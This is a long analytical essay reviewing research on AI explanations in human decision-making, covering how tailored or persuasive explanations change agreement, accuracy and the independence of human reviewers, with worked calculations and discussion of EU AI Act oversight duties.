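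So the most persuasive reason in the model is a new fact that matters by the person's own criteria. A tailored explanation uses those criteria but adds no new fact. Participants in the blending experiment could read each profile for themselves, so many of their disagreements with the AI must have been about how to weigh the facts. An explanation that displays the participant's own weights hides this. If the AI appears to weigh everything as they do and still reaches a different answer, they would naturally conclude that they had made a mistake. Tailoring would then work by making a disagreement about weights look like an oversight. This is a conjecture, because the model doesn't include false explanations, but it would explain why participants gave way to an AI whose real reasons they might have rejected.

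In the model, a doctor who sees only the AI's answer has to average over the possible reasons for it. Because she may have overlooked something, she can end up accepting advice that she would have refused if she had seen the comprehension difference plainly. Li, Li and colleagues cite experiments by Clement and others and by DeStefano and others, in which people complied more with drug and stock-control recommendations that came with less explanation. If so, a faithful explanation often reduces agreement with an AI, because it lets people see when they really disagree with it. In the model, a doctor who cares only about being right does better with that information than without it.

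People may also find it embarrassing to change their minds. Admitting an oversight is easier than admitting that a machine has better judgment, and in an extension of the model, less skilled doctors reject good advice to avoid looking less skilled. Li, Li and colleagues cite Almog (2025), who found that people used an AI less when others could more easily see them relying on it during a disagreement, and Liu and others (2026), who found that drivers were less likely to follow an AI's recommendations when these contradicted their past experience and what their peers did. A familiar reason might therefore help people save face, though neither study tested this directly.

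The mathematics depends heavily on the assumption that nobody sees signs that aren't there. If people instead sometimes imagined signs but never missed one, comprehension differences would be the more persuasive kind, and hiding the reasons would make the AI less persuasive. The result also covers only cases where the doctor says "healthy" and the AI says "ill". In the opposite case, she changes her mind only if the AI relies on a different sign from hers. As real-world support, Li, Li and colleagues cite a finding by Lebovitz and others that radiologists rely on AI more for lung cancer, where the difficulty is mostly spotting a nodule, than for breast imaging, where it is more about interpreting what they see. That finding fits the result, but the two kinds of work could differ in many other ways.

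### What an odd reason can reveal

An odd reason can be a warning if people check the AI against their own intuitions. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, where they asked 26 people to think aloud while guessing either incomes from census profiles or professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI that was wrong on six. The explanation was a set of LIME scores for half the cases and two similar cases from the training data for the other half, shown with the AI's predictions and the true answers.

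The researchers identified three ways participants came to overrule the AI. Some had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, so they ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others relied on a sense of the AI's limitations. Still others found fault with the AI's reasons. One participant read a biography of an "adjunct clinical lecturer" and noticed that the AI had picked up on "university" but not on "adjunct", a word they took as a sign that the person wasn't a professor. An explanation tailored to this participant would have highlighted "adjunct" and so removed the objection.

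Making every reason look familiar destroys information, and how much depends on how often odd reasons go with wrong answers. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a reader finds its reasons odd in 16 of those 80 and in 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. The AI is then right in 57% of the cases with odd reasons (16 of 28) and 89% of the cases with familiar ones (64 of 72). If a designer makes every reason look familiar, the AI is still right 80% of the time, but a reader who has learned to trust familiar reasons will go on treating each prediction as 89% likely to be right.

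Intuition often didn't help the participants. When they knew little about a case, they studied the explanation more closely and tended to defer to the AI if they found nothing clearly wrong. One participant who didn't know much about an occupation studied the LIME scores for a long time, found nothing unbelievable in them, and accepted the prediction. This suggests that readers may accept a reason that doesn't match their own, as long as it doesn't provoke an objection. Some participants who looked for faults revised their own views about the features instead. Chen, Liao and colleagues found that LIME scores increased over-reliance overall, while the similar cases reduced it. The participants were mostly highly educated people with experience of machine learning, so others might find fewer faults or different ones.

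An odd reason can also be a good one. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as important, which most people find silly. The hotels were all in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood, so the city's name was a useful clue. A reader who relied on intuition would have seen the model's use of "Chicago" as a flaw.

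## When more agreement means better decisions

If a tailored explanation raises a person's agreement rate by 5 percentage points, their accuracy could rise or fall by up to 5 points, depending on how many of the predictions they newly accept are right.

### Agreeing with right and wrong predictions

In a task with two possible answers, three numbers determine both the agreement rate and the person's accuracy. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the share of its right predictions that the person agrees with, and $w$ the share of its wrong predictions that the person agrees with. Then

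$$\text{agreement} = pc + (1-p)w$$

$$\text{accuracy} = pc + (1-p)(1-w)$$

The second formula holds because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. The two formulas share the term $pc$, so accepting more right predictions raises agreement and accuracy by the same amount, while accepting more wrong ones raises agreement by as much as it lowers accuracy.

Someone who always agrees has $c = w = 1$, and their accuracy is $p$. Full agreement therefore can't beat the AI alone. The pair does better than the AI only if

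$$(1-p)(1-w) > p(1-c),$$

which means that the person must catch more of the AI's mistakes than they make by rejecting its right answers.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give an example of how little an agreement rate reveals. If the AI is right in two thirds of cases and the person agrees with it in two thirds of cases, the person's accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%. (They also give a range of 43.3% to 77.7% for 90% agreement, which looks like a slip. A person who overrides 10% of the predictions can end up at most 10 points above or below the AI's 66.7%.)

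### The film reviews with fewer mistakes

In the film-review study where greyed-out words improved decisions, half of the AI's predictions were wrong. Lai and colleagues reported agreement and over-reliance ($w$), so we can solve the first formula for $c$. With the original highlights, $0.690 = 0.5c + 0.5 \times 0.444$, so participants agreed with 93.6% of the right predictions. With the tailored highlights, they agreed with 95.1%. With these values, the second formula gives the reported accuracies of 74.6% and 81.8%.

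On a normal set of reviews, the same AI was right 85.2% of the time. If people responded to its right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, the results would be as follows.

| AI's accuracy | Highlights | Agreement | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the experiment) | Original | 69.0% | 74.6% |
| 50% (the experiment) | Tailored | 63.3% | 81.8% |
| 85.2% (calculated) | Original | 86.3% | 88.0% |
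| 85.2% (calculated) | Tailored | 85.7% | 91.2% |

Tailoring would still cut people's mistakes by about a quarter, from 12.0% of decisions to 8.8%. But agreement would fall by just 0.6 points, so someone tracking only agreement would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same if the AI made fewer errors, which is doubtful. Someone who notices the AI misreading every second review has good reason to stay alert, and might check less carefully if it misread one in seven. Over-reliance would then be higher than in the experiment. The study also had no group that judged reviews without the AI, so we can't tell whether participants needed it.

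### The case for following the AI more often

If an explanation raises both $c$ and $w$ by the same amount $d$, accuracy changes by

$$pd - (1-p)d = (2p-1)d.$$

More agreement with an AI improves decisions if the AI is right more than half the time. When the AI is right 85.2% of the time, each extra percentage point of agreement adds 0.7 points of accuracy.

However, an equal rise is a generous assumption, because it would require participants to tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones fairly well. With the original highlights, they disagreed with 6.4% of the right predictions and 55.6% of the wrong ones. To raise both $c$ and $w$ by 5 points, they would have to drop 78% of their disagreements with right predictions but only 9% of their disagreements with wrong ones.

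A person who has no idea which of their disagreements are mistaken would be expected to give up the same share of both. Call that share $s$, and write $A$ for the person's accuracy beforehand. The new accuracy is

$$A' = A + s(p - A).$$

Accuracy moves towards the AI's by an amount that depends on $s$. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income task, switching to the AI's answer in a random half of disagreements would have raised people's accuracy from 65% to 70%, halfway to the AI's 75%. In the film-review calculation at the ordinary error rate, people with the original highlights have an accuracy of 88.0%, above the AI's 85.2%. Switching in a random half of their disagreements would lower their accuracy to 86.6%.

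*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Accepting advice more readily improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate.

So there is a good case for agreement when the AI is clearly more accurate and people can't tell which of its predictions are wrong, which is a common situation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure of the answer should accept the AI's. If the AI turns out to be wrong, the usual definition of over-reliance would count this as a failure. Fok and Weld call that definition *outcome-graded*. They prefer a *strategy-graded* one, under which reliance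 is appropriate if the person relied on whoever was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time. They point out that two identical loan applications can get the same advice and turn out differently, and then following the advice would count as appropriate in one case and not in the other under the outcome-graded definition.

Some recent evidence fits the case for agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without them (37.7% and 40.0%, p = .515). Overall, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system displayed the advice. The paper warns against reading this increase as evidence that explanations help people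 tell correct advice from wrong.

Explanations can also increase agreement mainly when the AI is wrong. Jakubik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 121 people decided whether to lend money to applicants. The AI was right on 8 of the 12 applications. Some participants saw the profit or loss the AI predicted from lending and from not lending. They tended to follow the AI more often than people who saw no explanation or who saw a list of important features, especially when the AI was wrong. These results are preliminary, but people may find a predicted loss in dollars hard to ignore even when the prediction is bad.

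If people can't spot the AI's errors and the AI is more accurate than they are, their best policy is to agree every time, but then they contribute nothing to accuracy. Fok and Weld ask whether such an AI should operate alone, and think it naive to believe that a person who trusts it blindly provides meaningful oversight. They accept that the law sometimes requires a human decision-maker, and that explanations which increase trust could then bring decisions closer to the AI's accuracy. But a designer who knows the AI is much more accurate could just tell people so, which would give them an honest reason to follow it.

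### Explanations that let people check the answer

A person who could recognize the AI's errors would make better decisions than someone who accepts or rejects its answers without checking them. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can help people recognize these errors only if it lets them verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze in which the AI says a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, people have to solve the maze themselves or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws its path, they can check whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is quick even when finding one would take a long time, so people can accept the answers that pass the check and spend their effort on the rest. This can work even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

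Even in this case, the explanation lets people verify only one kind of answer. If the line crosses a wall, the AI's path is wrong, but another path may exist. Fok and Weld also consider the question of which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They expect that showing a path to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help much, because people would still have to find the distances to the other two. Showing the shortest paths to all three exits would let people compare the distances.

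Feature scores rarely allow this kind of check. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the praise is a sensible reason, but the reviewer may go on to say the film was terrible. Fok and Weld call this "plausible but wrong". The AI can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead people to reject a correct answer. Even if they don't, they have to work out the answer for themselves and so save no time. When the question is whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can check the answer at the time of the decision, however good the explanation.

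Fok and Weld sort 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and AI together did better than either alone. Both were true of five results and neither of 21. In the other three, the pair did better than either alone without verification, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's predictions and confidence. The pattern is neat, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results had been published.

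*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a later study of chatbots that analyse data, fits their argument. Some participants could follow a citation from a chatbot's claim to the steps and results of the analysis behind it. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the computer code. The code describes the same analysis, so how easy the evidence is to read apparently matters. But participants only rated claims, and people might act differently when making a decision.

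On this view, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than one might expect. A path through a maze is useful even if the AI found its answer some other way, because the reader can check that the path works. This doesn't justify a tailored explanation that reports false feature weights, since they give the reader no way to check the answer.

### What an explanation could be worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes measuring an explanation by how much it improves decisions. It compares people with an ideal reasoner who knows how all the available information relates to the truth and always makes the best decision.

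Write $R_{\varnothing}$ for the ideal reasoner's score when it knows only how common each answer is, $R_X$ for its score when it also sees the facts of the case, and $R_H$ for its score when it sees only the decision a person made without the explanation. $B_E$ and $B_0$ are real people's scores with and without the explanation. Guo and colleagues then define three values:

$$\text{theoretic value} = R_X - R_{\varnothing}$$

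$$\text{human-complementary value} = R_X - R_H$$

$$\text{behavioural value} = B_E - B_0$$

Suppose half the reviews in a set of hotel reviews are fake, so calling every review fake gives 50% accuracy. If the best possible use of the text gives 90%, reading the reviews can add at most 40 points, which is the theoretic value. If an ideal reasoner who saw only people's own verdicts would get 60%, people's judgments already capture 10 of those points, and the human-complementary value is the remaining 30. If people score 58% without a particular explanation and 66% with it, the explanation's behavioural value is 8 points.

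The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for the ideal reasoner, because software computes it from the facts of the case and the AI's prediction, both of which the reasoner already has. Explanations can help real people only because they don't make full use of those facts. The same applies to tailored explanations, which also draw on the person's own weights, because those weights add no facts about the case.

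Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse two earlier studies. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. In the other, by Bansal and others, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words from LIME | +10 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 |
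| Fake hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 |
| Book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 |

The difference between the tasks makes sense because people were poor at spotting fake reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. They needed less help to recognize a positive review, and most of the explanations added almost nothing useful to what their own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this disappointing result, although they made the prediction only after the experiment.

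Random highlights improved accuracy by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 10, which overlaps the interval of 7 to 13 for the real LIME highlights. Much of the benefit therefore may not have come from the content of the explanation. A likely reason is that explanations of any kind made participants more willing to accept the AI's answers, and the AI was far more accurate than they were. A positive behavioural value means that people made better decisions, but we can't tell from it whether they learned to spot errors or became more compliant.

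Guo and colleagues argue, against Fok and Weld, that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer. For example, a statement that the model is unreliable doesn't verify anything, but it may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge. This is a fair objection to the claim that only verification helps, but less of a problem for Fok and Weld's narrower claim, which is about doing better than either the person or the AI alone. Fok and Weld count Lai and Tan's experiment as a failure by that standard, even though explanations improved people's accuracy.

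### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested whether different kinds of help suit different tasks. In its first experiment, participants chose the missing panel in a visual pattern, and explanations did not improve their accuracy beyond the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%. Their confidence nonetheless rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale (p = .010).

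The two later experiments gave each kind of help to a separate group of 20 people. One used visual puzzles again, and the other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admissions test for American law schools. Each participant answered ten hard questions, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six. The questions had more than two options, so a person could reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another. The table therefore shows how often people found the *correct* answer when the AI was wrong.

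| Task | Information shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% (calculated) |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
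| LSAT | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people without the AI were right only 24.6% of the time. All four groups that saw its answers were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, and didn't differ significantly from each other. Agreement is most useful in cases like this, where the AI is much more accurate than people working alone. The AI could solve 60% of the puzzles, and the best group did about as well.

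People given the language model's explanations of the LSAT questions accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which an increase in compliance alone can't achieve. They were significantly more accurate than every other group and were the only group to exceed the AI's 60% accuracy. When the AI was wrong, they still missed the correct answer more than half the time.

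A plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that written explanations are easier to check for LSAT questions than for visual puzzles. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. To check a description of a visual pattern, the reader first has to turn it back into shapes. But ease of checking can't be the only thing that matters, because the experts' explanations were also in words and worked less well. The puzzle groups also received answers from different AI models, so comparisons between their kinds of help are less certain.

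The LSAT result needs replication for other reasons. The groups were small, the participants were students with science and engineering backgrounds, and nobody answered the LSAT questions without AI. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy as for recovery from the AI's errors, which suggests a copying mistake.

The researchers also tried a simple rule on the visual puzzle data that accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule agreed with 95.0% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 31.2% of its wrong ones, so most of the gain came from agreeing more often when the AI was right. However, the rule depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, and the language model often gave very high probabilities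 to wrong answers on the LSAT questions. According to a mathematical analysis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people may even decide better with a less accurate AI if its confidence better indicates when it is right.

### Promoting a book or helping people judge it

Researchers on recommender systems faced the same choice of goals twenty years ago. *Explaining Recommendations* (Bilgic and Mooney, 2005) separated *promotion*, convincing people to accept a recommendation, from *satisfaction*, helping them judge accurately how much they will like the item. Participants rated a book after seeing only the system's explanation for recommending it, then again after examining the book. The two ratings should match if the explanation was good, but the first would be too high if the explanation only promoted the book.

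One explanation was a chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the book. Earlier research had found such charts persuasive, but they led Bilgic and Mooney's participants to overestimate the books. Participants judged more accurately when the explanation listed matching keywords from the book's description, or showed which of their own past ratings had most influenced the recommendation. The explanation based on their ratings was highly personal, so an explanation can be tailored to someone's tastes without promoting the item. It described how the person had actually influenced the recommendation, whereas a blended explanation can describe an influence that didn't exist.

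Deliberate persuasion did no better in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Of the 80 participants who saw only an AI's predictions, 24 (30%) were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar when a language model added neutral explanations, and lower when the explanations were persuasive, whether slightly or extremely so. The analysis was exploratory, but the result would fit with persuasion making people give up some of their correct disagreements with the AI.

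### What to report besides agreement

To show that extra agreement is worth having, a study should at least report separately how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. It should also report the AI's accuracy on the cases in the experiment and in normal use. Readers can then repeat the film-review calculation for other error rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, also cautions that agreement alone doesn't show when people were correct or how the advice influenced them.

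People's first answers matter as well. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets aside cases where the person already agreed with the AI. It then measures how often people switch when they are wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. An overall switch rate doesn't separate these cases. A study also needs one group that works without the AI and another that sees only its predictions, to show whether the explanation added anything.

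Signal detection theory offers a compact way to separate better judgment from greater willingness to agree. In the notation used here, sensitivity is

$$d' = z(c) - z(w),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the film reviews, sensitivity rises from about 1.66 with the original highlights to 2.14 with the tailored ones, while the general tendency to accept the AI's answer falls only slightly. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that tailoring mainly helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

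The way people make decisions can also change without affecting their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received recommendations were about as accurate as people who used a different kind of support, but they required less evidence before deciding. Domain experts showed this effect too. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Telling people the AI's accuracy might fix the first problem but wouldn't help them find its errors.

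Researchers should also make sure participants know what counts as a good decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a study can call people's decisions flawed only if an ideal reasoner could have found the best decision from the information they received. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. So participants need to know how the researchers will score their answers and have some evidence of how the AI's predictions relate to the truth. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In the other 29, what looked like over-reliance or under-reliance may partly have been reasonable guesses about how accurate the AI was.

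## What is lost when the person's judgment follows the AI's

People can follow an AI for good reasons, and be right more often because of it, but still stop working as a check on it. Organisations that keep a person involved usually want both a good decision and a chance of noticing when the AI is wrong. Noticing the AI's errors requires an *independent decision*, meaning one the person reaches by judging the evidence for themselves, so that the AI's errors don't cause theirs.

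### The errors a reviewer catches

Suppose an AI answers a question with two possible answers correctly in 85% of cases, and a reviewer working alone does so in 70%. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated, so the reviewer is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the rest. In 100 cases, the AI makes 15 errors. The reviewer gets 10.5 of those cases right (70%), and both are wrong in the other 4.5.

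If the reviewer now sees the AI's answer first, adopts it in 60% of cases without looking further, and judges the rest as before, they examine only 6 of the AI's 15 errors and catch 70% of those.

| Per 100 cases | Reviewer judges every case | Reviewer adopts the AI's answer in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer is right | 70 | 79 |
| Reviewer catches an AI error | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Both are wrong | 4.5 | 10.8 |
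| Reviewer and AI disagree | 36 | 14.4 |

The reviewer's accuracy rises by 9 points, but the share of the AI's errors that they catch falls from 70% to 28%. Measuring only accuracy would miss this loss. The reviewer and the AI are also wrong together more often, and those cases are hard to find afterwards because in the records they look like any other agreement.

A tailored explanation that raises agreement, as the blended ones did in Yang, Kagawa and Baba's income and dating tasks, could push that 60% upwards. At 80%, the reviewer would catch 14% of the AI's errors. (This assumes that the reviewer picks the cases to wave through at random. Someone who can sense which predictions are doubtful would catch more, but a familiar-looking reason takes away one of the things they could go by.)

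### Why errors that differ are worth more

Two judges' errors can coincide even if neither influences the other. Write $a$ and $b$ for their error rates and $\rho$ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)} .$$

For the AI and the reviewer in the example, $a$ is 0.15 and $b$ is 0.30.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the AI's errors the reviewer catches |
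|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 11.0% | 26% |
| 0.64 | 15.0% | 0% |

The reviewer is right 70% of the time in every row. In the last row, they are wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, so although they judge competently overall, they catch none of the AI's mistakes.

Correlated errors also make agreement between the AI and the reviewer weaker evidence that an answer is right. When their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right 93% of the time. When the reviewer adopts the AI's answer in 60% of cases, the correlation between their errors rises to about 0.53, and an answer they agree on is right 87% of the time, hardly better than the AI's 85% alone.

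Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied how to combine two such judges in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*. People and image-recognition programs labelled the same distorted photographs, and a statistical model merged their answers, taking into account how confident each was. A person paired with a program could do better than two people or two programs. This could happen when one partner was less accurate than the other, as long as the gap stayed within a limit that depends on how correlated their confidence is. A less accurate judge can therefore add more than a more accurate one if it doesn't repeat its partner's mistakes.

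Hiding the AI's answer from a reviewer prevents only the shared errors that come from following its advice. A reviewer who judges alone can still miss many of the AI's errors when cases are hard for everybody or when the AI imitates past human decisions.

### Knowledge that only people have

In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found that people who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers converged and their "unique human knowledge" (what people know and an AI doesn't) shrank. When the researchers used the experimental data to simulate groups, those with AI assistance were far less effective than those without it.

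Better individuals can make a worse group. A majority vote among several reviewers like the one in the example shows how this can happen.

| Reviewers voting | Each judges alone | Each adopts the AI's answer in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% right | 79% right |
| 3 | 78% right | 84% right |
| 15 | 95% right | 85% right |

When fifteen people judge alone, their vote cancels out individual mistakes, but if they all rely on the same AI, the vote can't cancel out the AI's mistakes and is about as accurate as the AI alone. With three reviewers, the advice still helps. The table assumes that people's own errors are unrelated, which overstates the accuracy of the large unaided group, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures.

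Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the AI's advice as one remedy. Personalising the explanation is different because it gives each reader different reasons for the same prediction. When that prediction is wrong, it is wrong for all of them, and their different reasons hide how much their judgments have in common. Consistent with this, Yang, Kagawa and Baba found that alignment made people more uniform in how readily they followed the AI.

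The loss is easiest to see on questions the AI nearly always gets wrong. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments by Valerio Capraro and others, who deliberately chose six such questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. People working alone answered 27.5% correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with access to the AI. Nearly every correct answer came from a person's own knowledge, and people with access to the AI gave about two thirds fewer of them.

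People who could consult the AI also declined to answer far less often. They declined 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without AI, and in a replication the figures were 3% and 44%. An organisation can pass a question to somebody better informed when a person says "I don't know", but it can't do much with a confident wrong answer. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to make the AI fail. The paper has also not yet been peer reviewed.

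### Screening proposals for a health prize

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment to test whether written reasons make people better at overseeing an AI. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an early version of the research, they describe working with MIT Solve, a platform that runs competitions for social ventures. They recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners for the first round of screening of 48 real submissions to a challenge on global health equity. Screeners decided whether each submission met a minimum standard to go forward.

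The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions. In one, screeners worked without AI. In another, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission. In the third, they also saw GPT-4's written rationale, which was not tailored to the screener. Lane and colleagues stress that such a rationale is a plausible story to go with the recommendation and gives no real insight into how the model reached it.

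Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission with either kind of AI help. Seeing the rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a submission or failing it on an objective criterion. But when GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw the rationale. The effect was about the same for experts and non-experts.

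This is probably because screeners can check an objective complaint against the application, but can check a subjective one only against their own judgment, and they see the rationale before they have formed one. Mouse-tracking data partly fit this explanation. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 objected on objective grounds overruled it more often, especially when they had a rationale to examine. But people who already doubt a recommendation probably click more, so the clicking may not have caused the overruling.

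The researchers judged the quality of the decisions by comparing them with the verdicts of four human experts, but two versions of the research report different results. The conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that across 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI did better than people alone, and that rationales made people follow the AI more without improving their decisions. The newer version, as quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales substantially increased wrongful rejections, in which screeners rejected submissions that the experts would have advanced. The paper's explanation is that rationales discourage useful overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent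 verification".

It's uncertain whether the written reasons eliminated the whole benefit of the advice. According to both versions, people complied more but decided no better than with the recommendation alone. The persuasive explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* were likewise no real improvement over a prediction alone.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's summary of the newer version, puts agreement with GPT-4 at 54% for people who never saw its recommendation and roughly 75% for people who did, with or without a rationale. If those rounded figures are right, overall agreement barely showed the difference that mattered, which was in the rejections.

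If screeners and GPT-4 each passed about half of the submissions, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so 54% means the two were judging almost independently. Some of what the screeners gave up by following GPT-4 must have been noise, because the judgments of those who saw only its recommendation moved closer to the experts'. This is evidence that a loss of independence is not always a loss of knowledge.

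The benchmark is also only the opinion of four experts, who can share a blind spot, and nobody knows yet which of the 48 ventures will succeed. A venture wrongly rejected at the first stage usually gets no later chance to prove the screener wrong. The conference paper mentions signs that rationales may increase rejections of promising but unconventional submissions, where one would most want a person to know something the AI doesn't.

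### Asking several AIs

Consulting more AIs seems a natural response when one AI's errors go unnoticed. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba gave people advice from one, three or five AIs on the income, reoffending and dating tasks. The 348 participants were Japanese-speaking crowdworkers. Before seeing any advice, they were right 64% of the time on average. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each was right in 35 of the 50 cases. A language model turned the three most influential features into a short written explanation.

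Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one for income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (medians of 68% and 64%), but did not differ significantly for reoffending. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one in any task.

People responded strongly to unanimity. The table covers participants with three advisers, in cases where their own first answer differed from the majority's.

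| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched when one adviser dissented | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer when one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, people who were right and faced three wrong advisers gave up their answer about four times in five. With a single dissenter, they gave it up two times in five. But a dissenter also made people less likely to accept a majority that was right. With five advisers split three to two, advice didn't significantly improve accuracy, and in the income and reoffending tasks people ended up less confident than they had started.

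Tsuchiya and Baba interpret this as partly social conformity. Some participants did report pressure, and one wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". But someone reasoning well could equally have written that. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, and when all three agree they are right 93% of the time, so switching to their answer is usually sensible.

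However, the researchers trained all these advisers on the same 500 cases, so the advisers probably shared many errors. Tsuchiya and Baba count the lack of improvement from three advisers to five as evidence against simple vote-counting, but this seems too quick, because shared errors would also help explain it. The comparison between unanimous and divided panels is also weak because the researchers didn't assign which cases the advisers would disagree on. The panels split on different cases from those on which they agreed, and people may judge those cases differently whatever advice they get.

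Participants couldn't tell how much weight the agreement deserved. Five copies of one model will always agree, and Tsuchiya and Baba warn that an operator could manufacture an "artificial majority" this way. Giving the advisers faces, names and a chatty tone made no significant difference to accuracy or to how far people followed them. Tailoring might well make a difference, although nobody seems to have tested this. If a designer fitted all three explanations to the same reader, the advisers would seem to agree on the reader's own reasons as well as on the answer.

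### What human oversight presupposes in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

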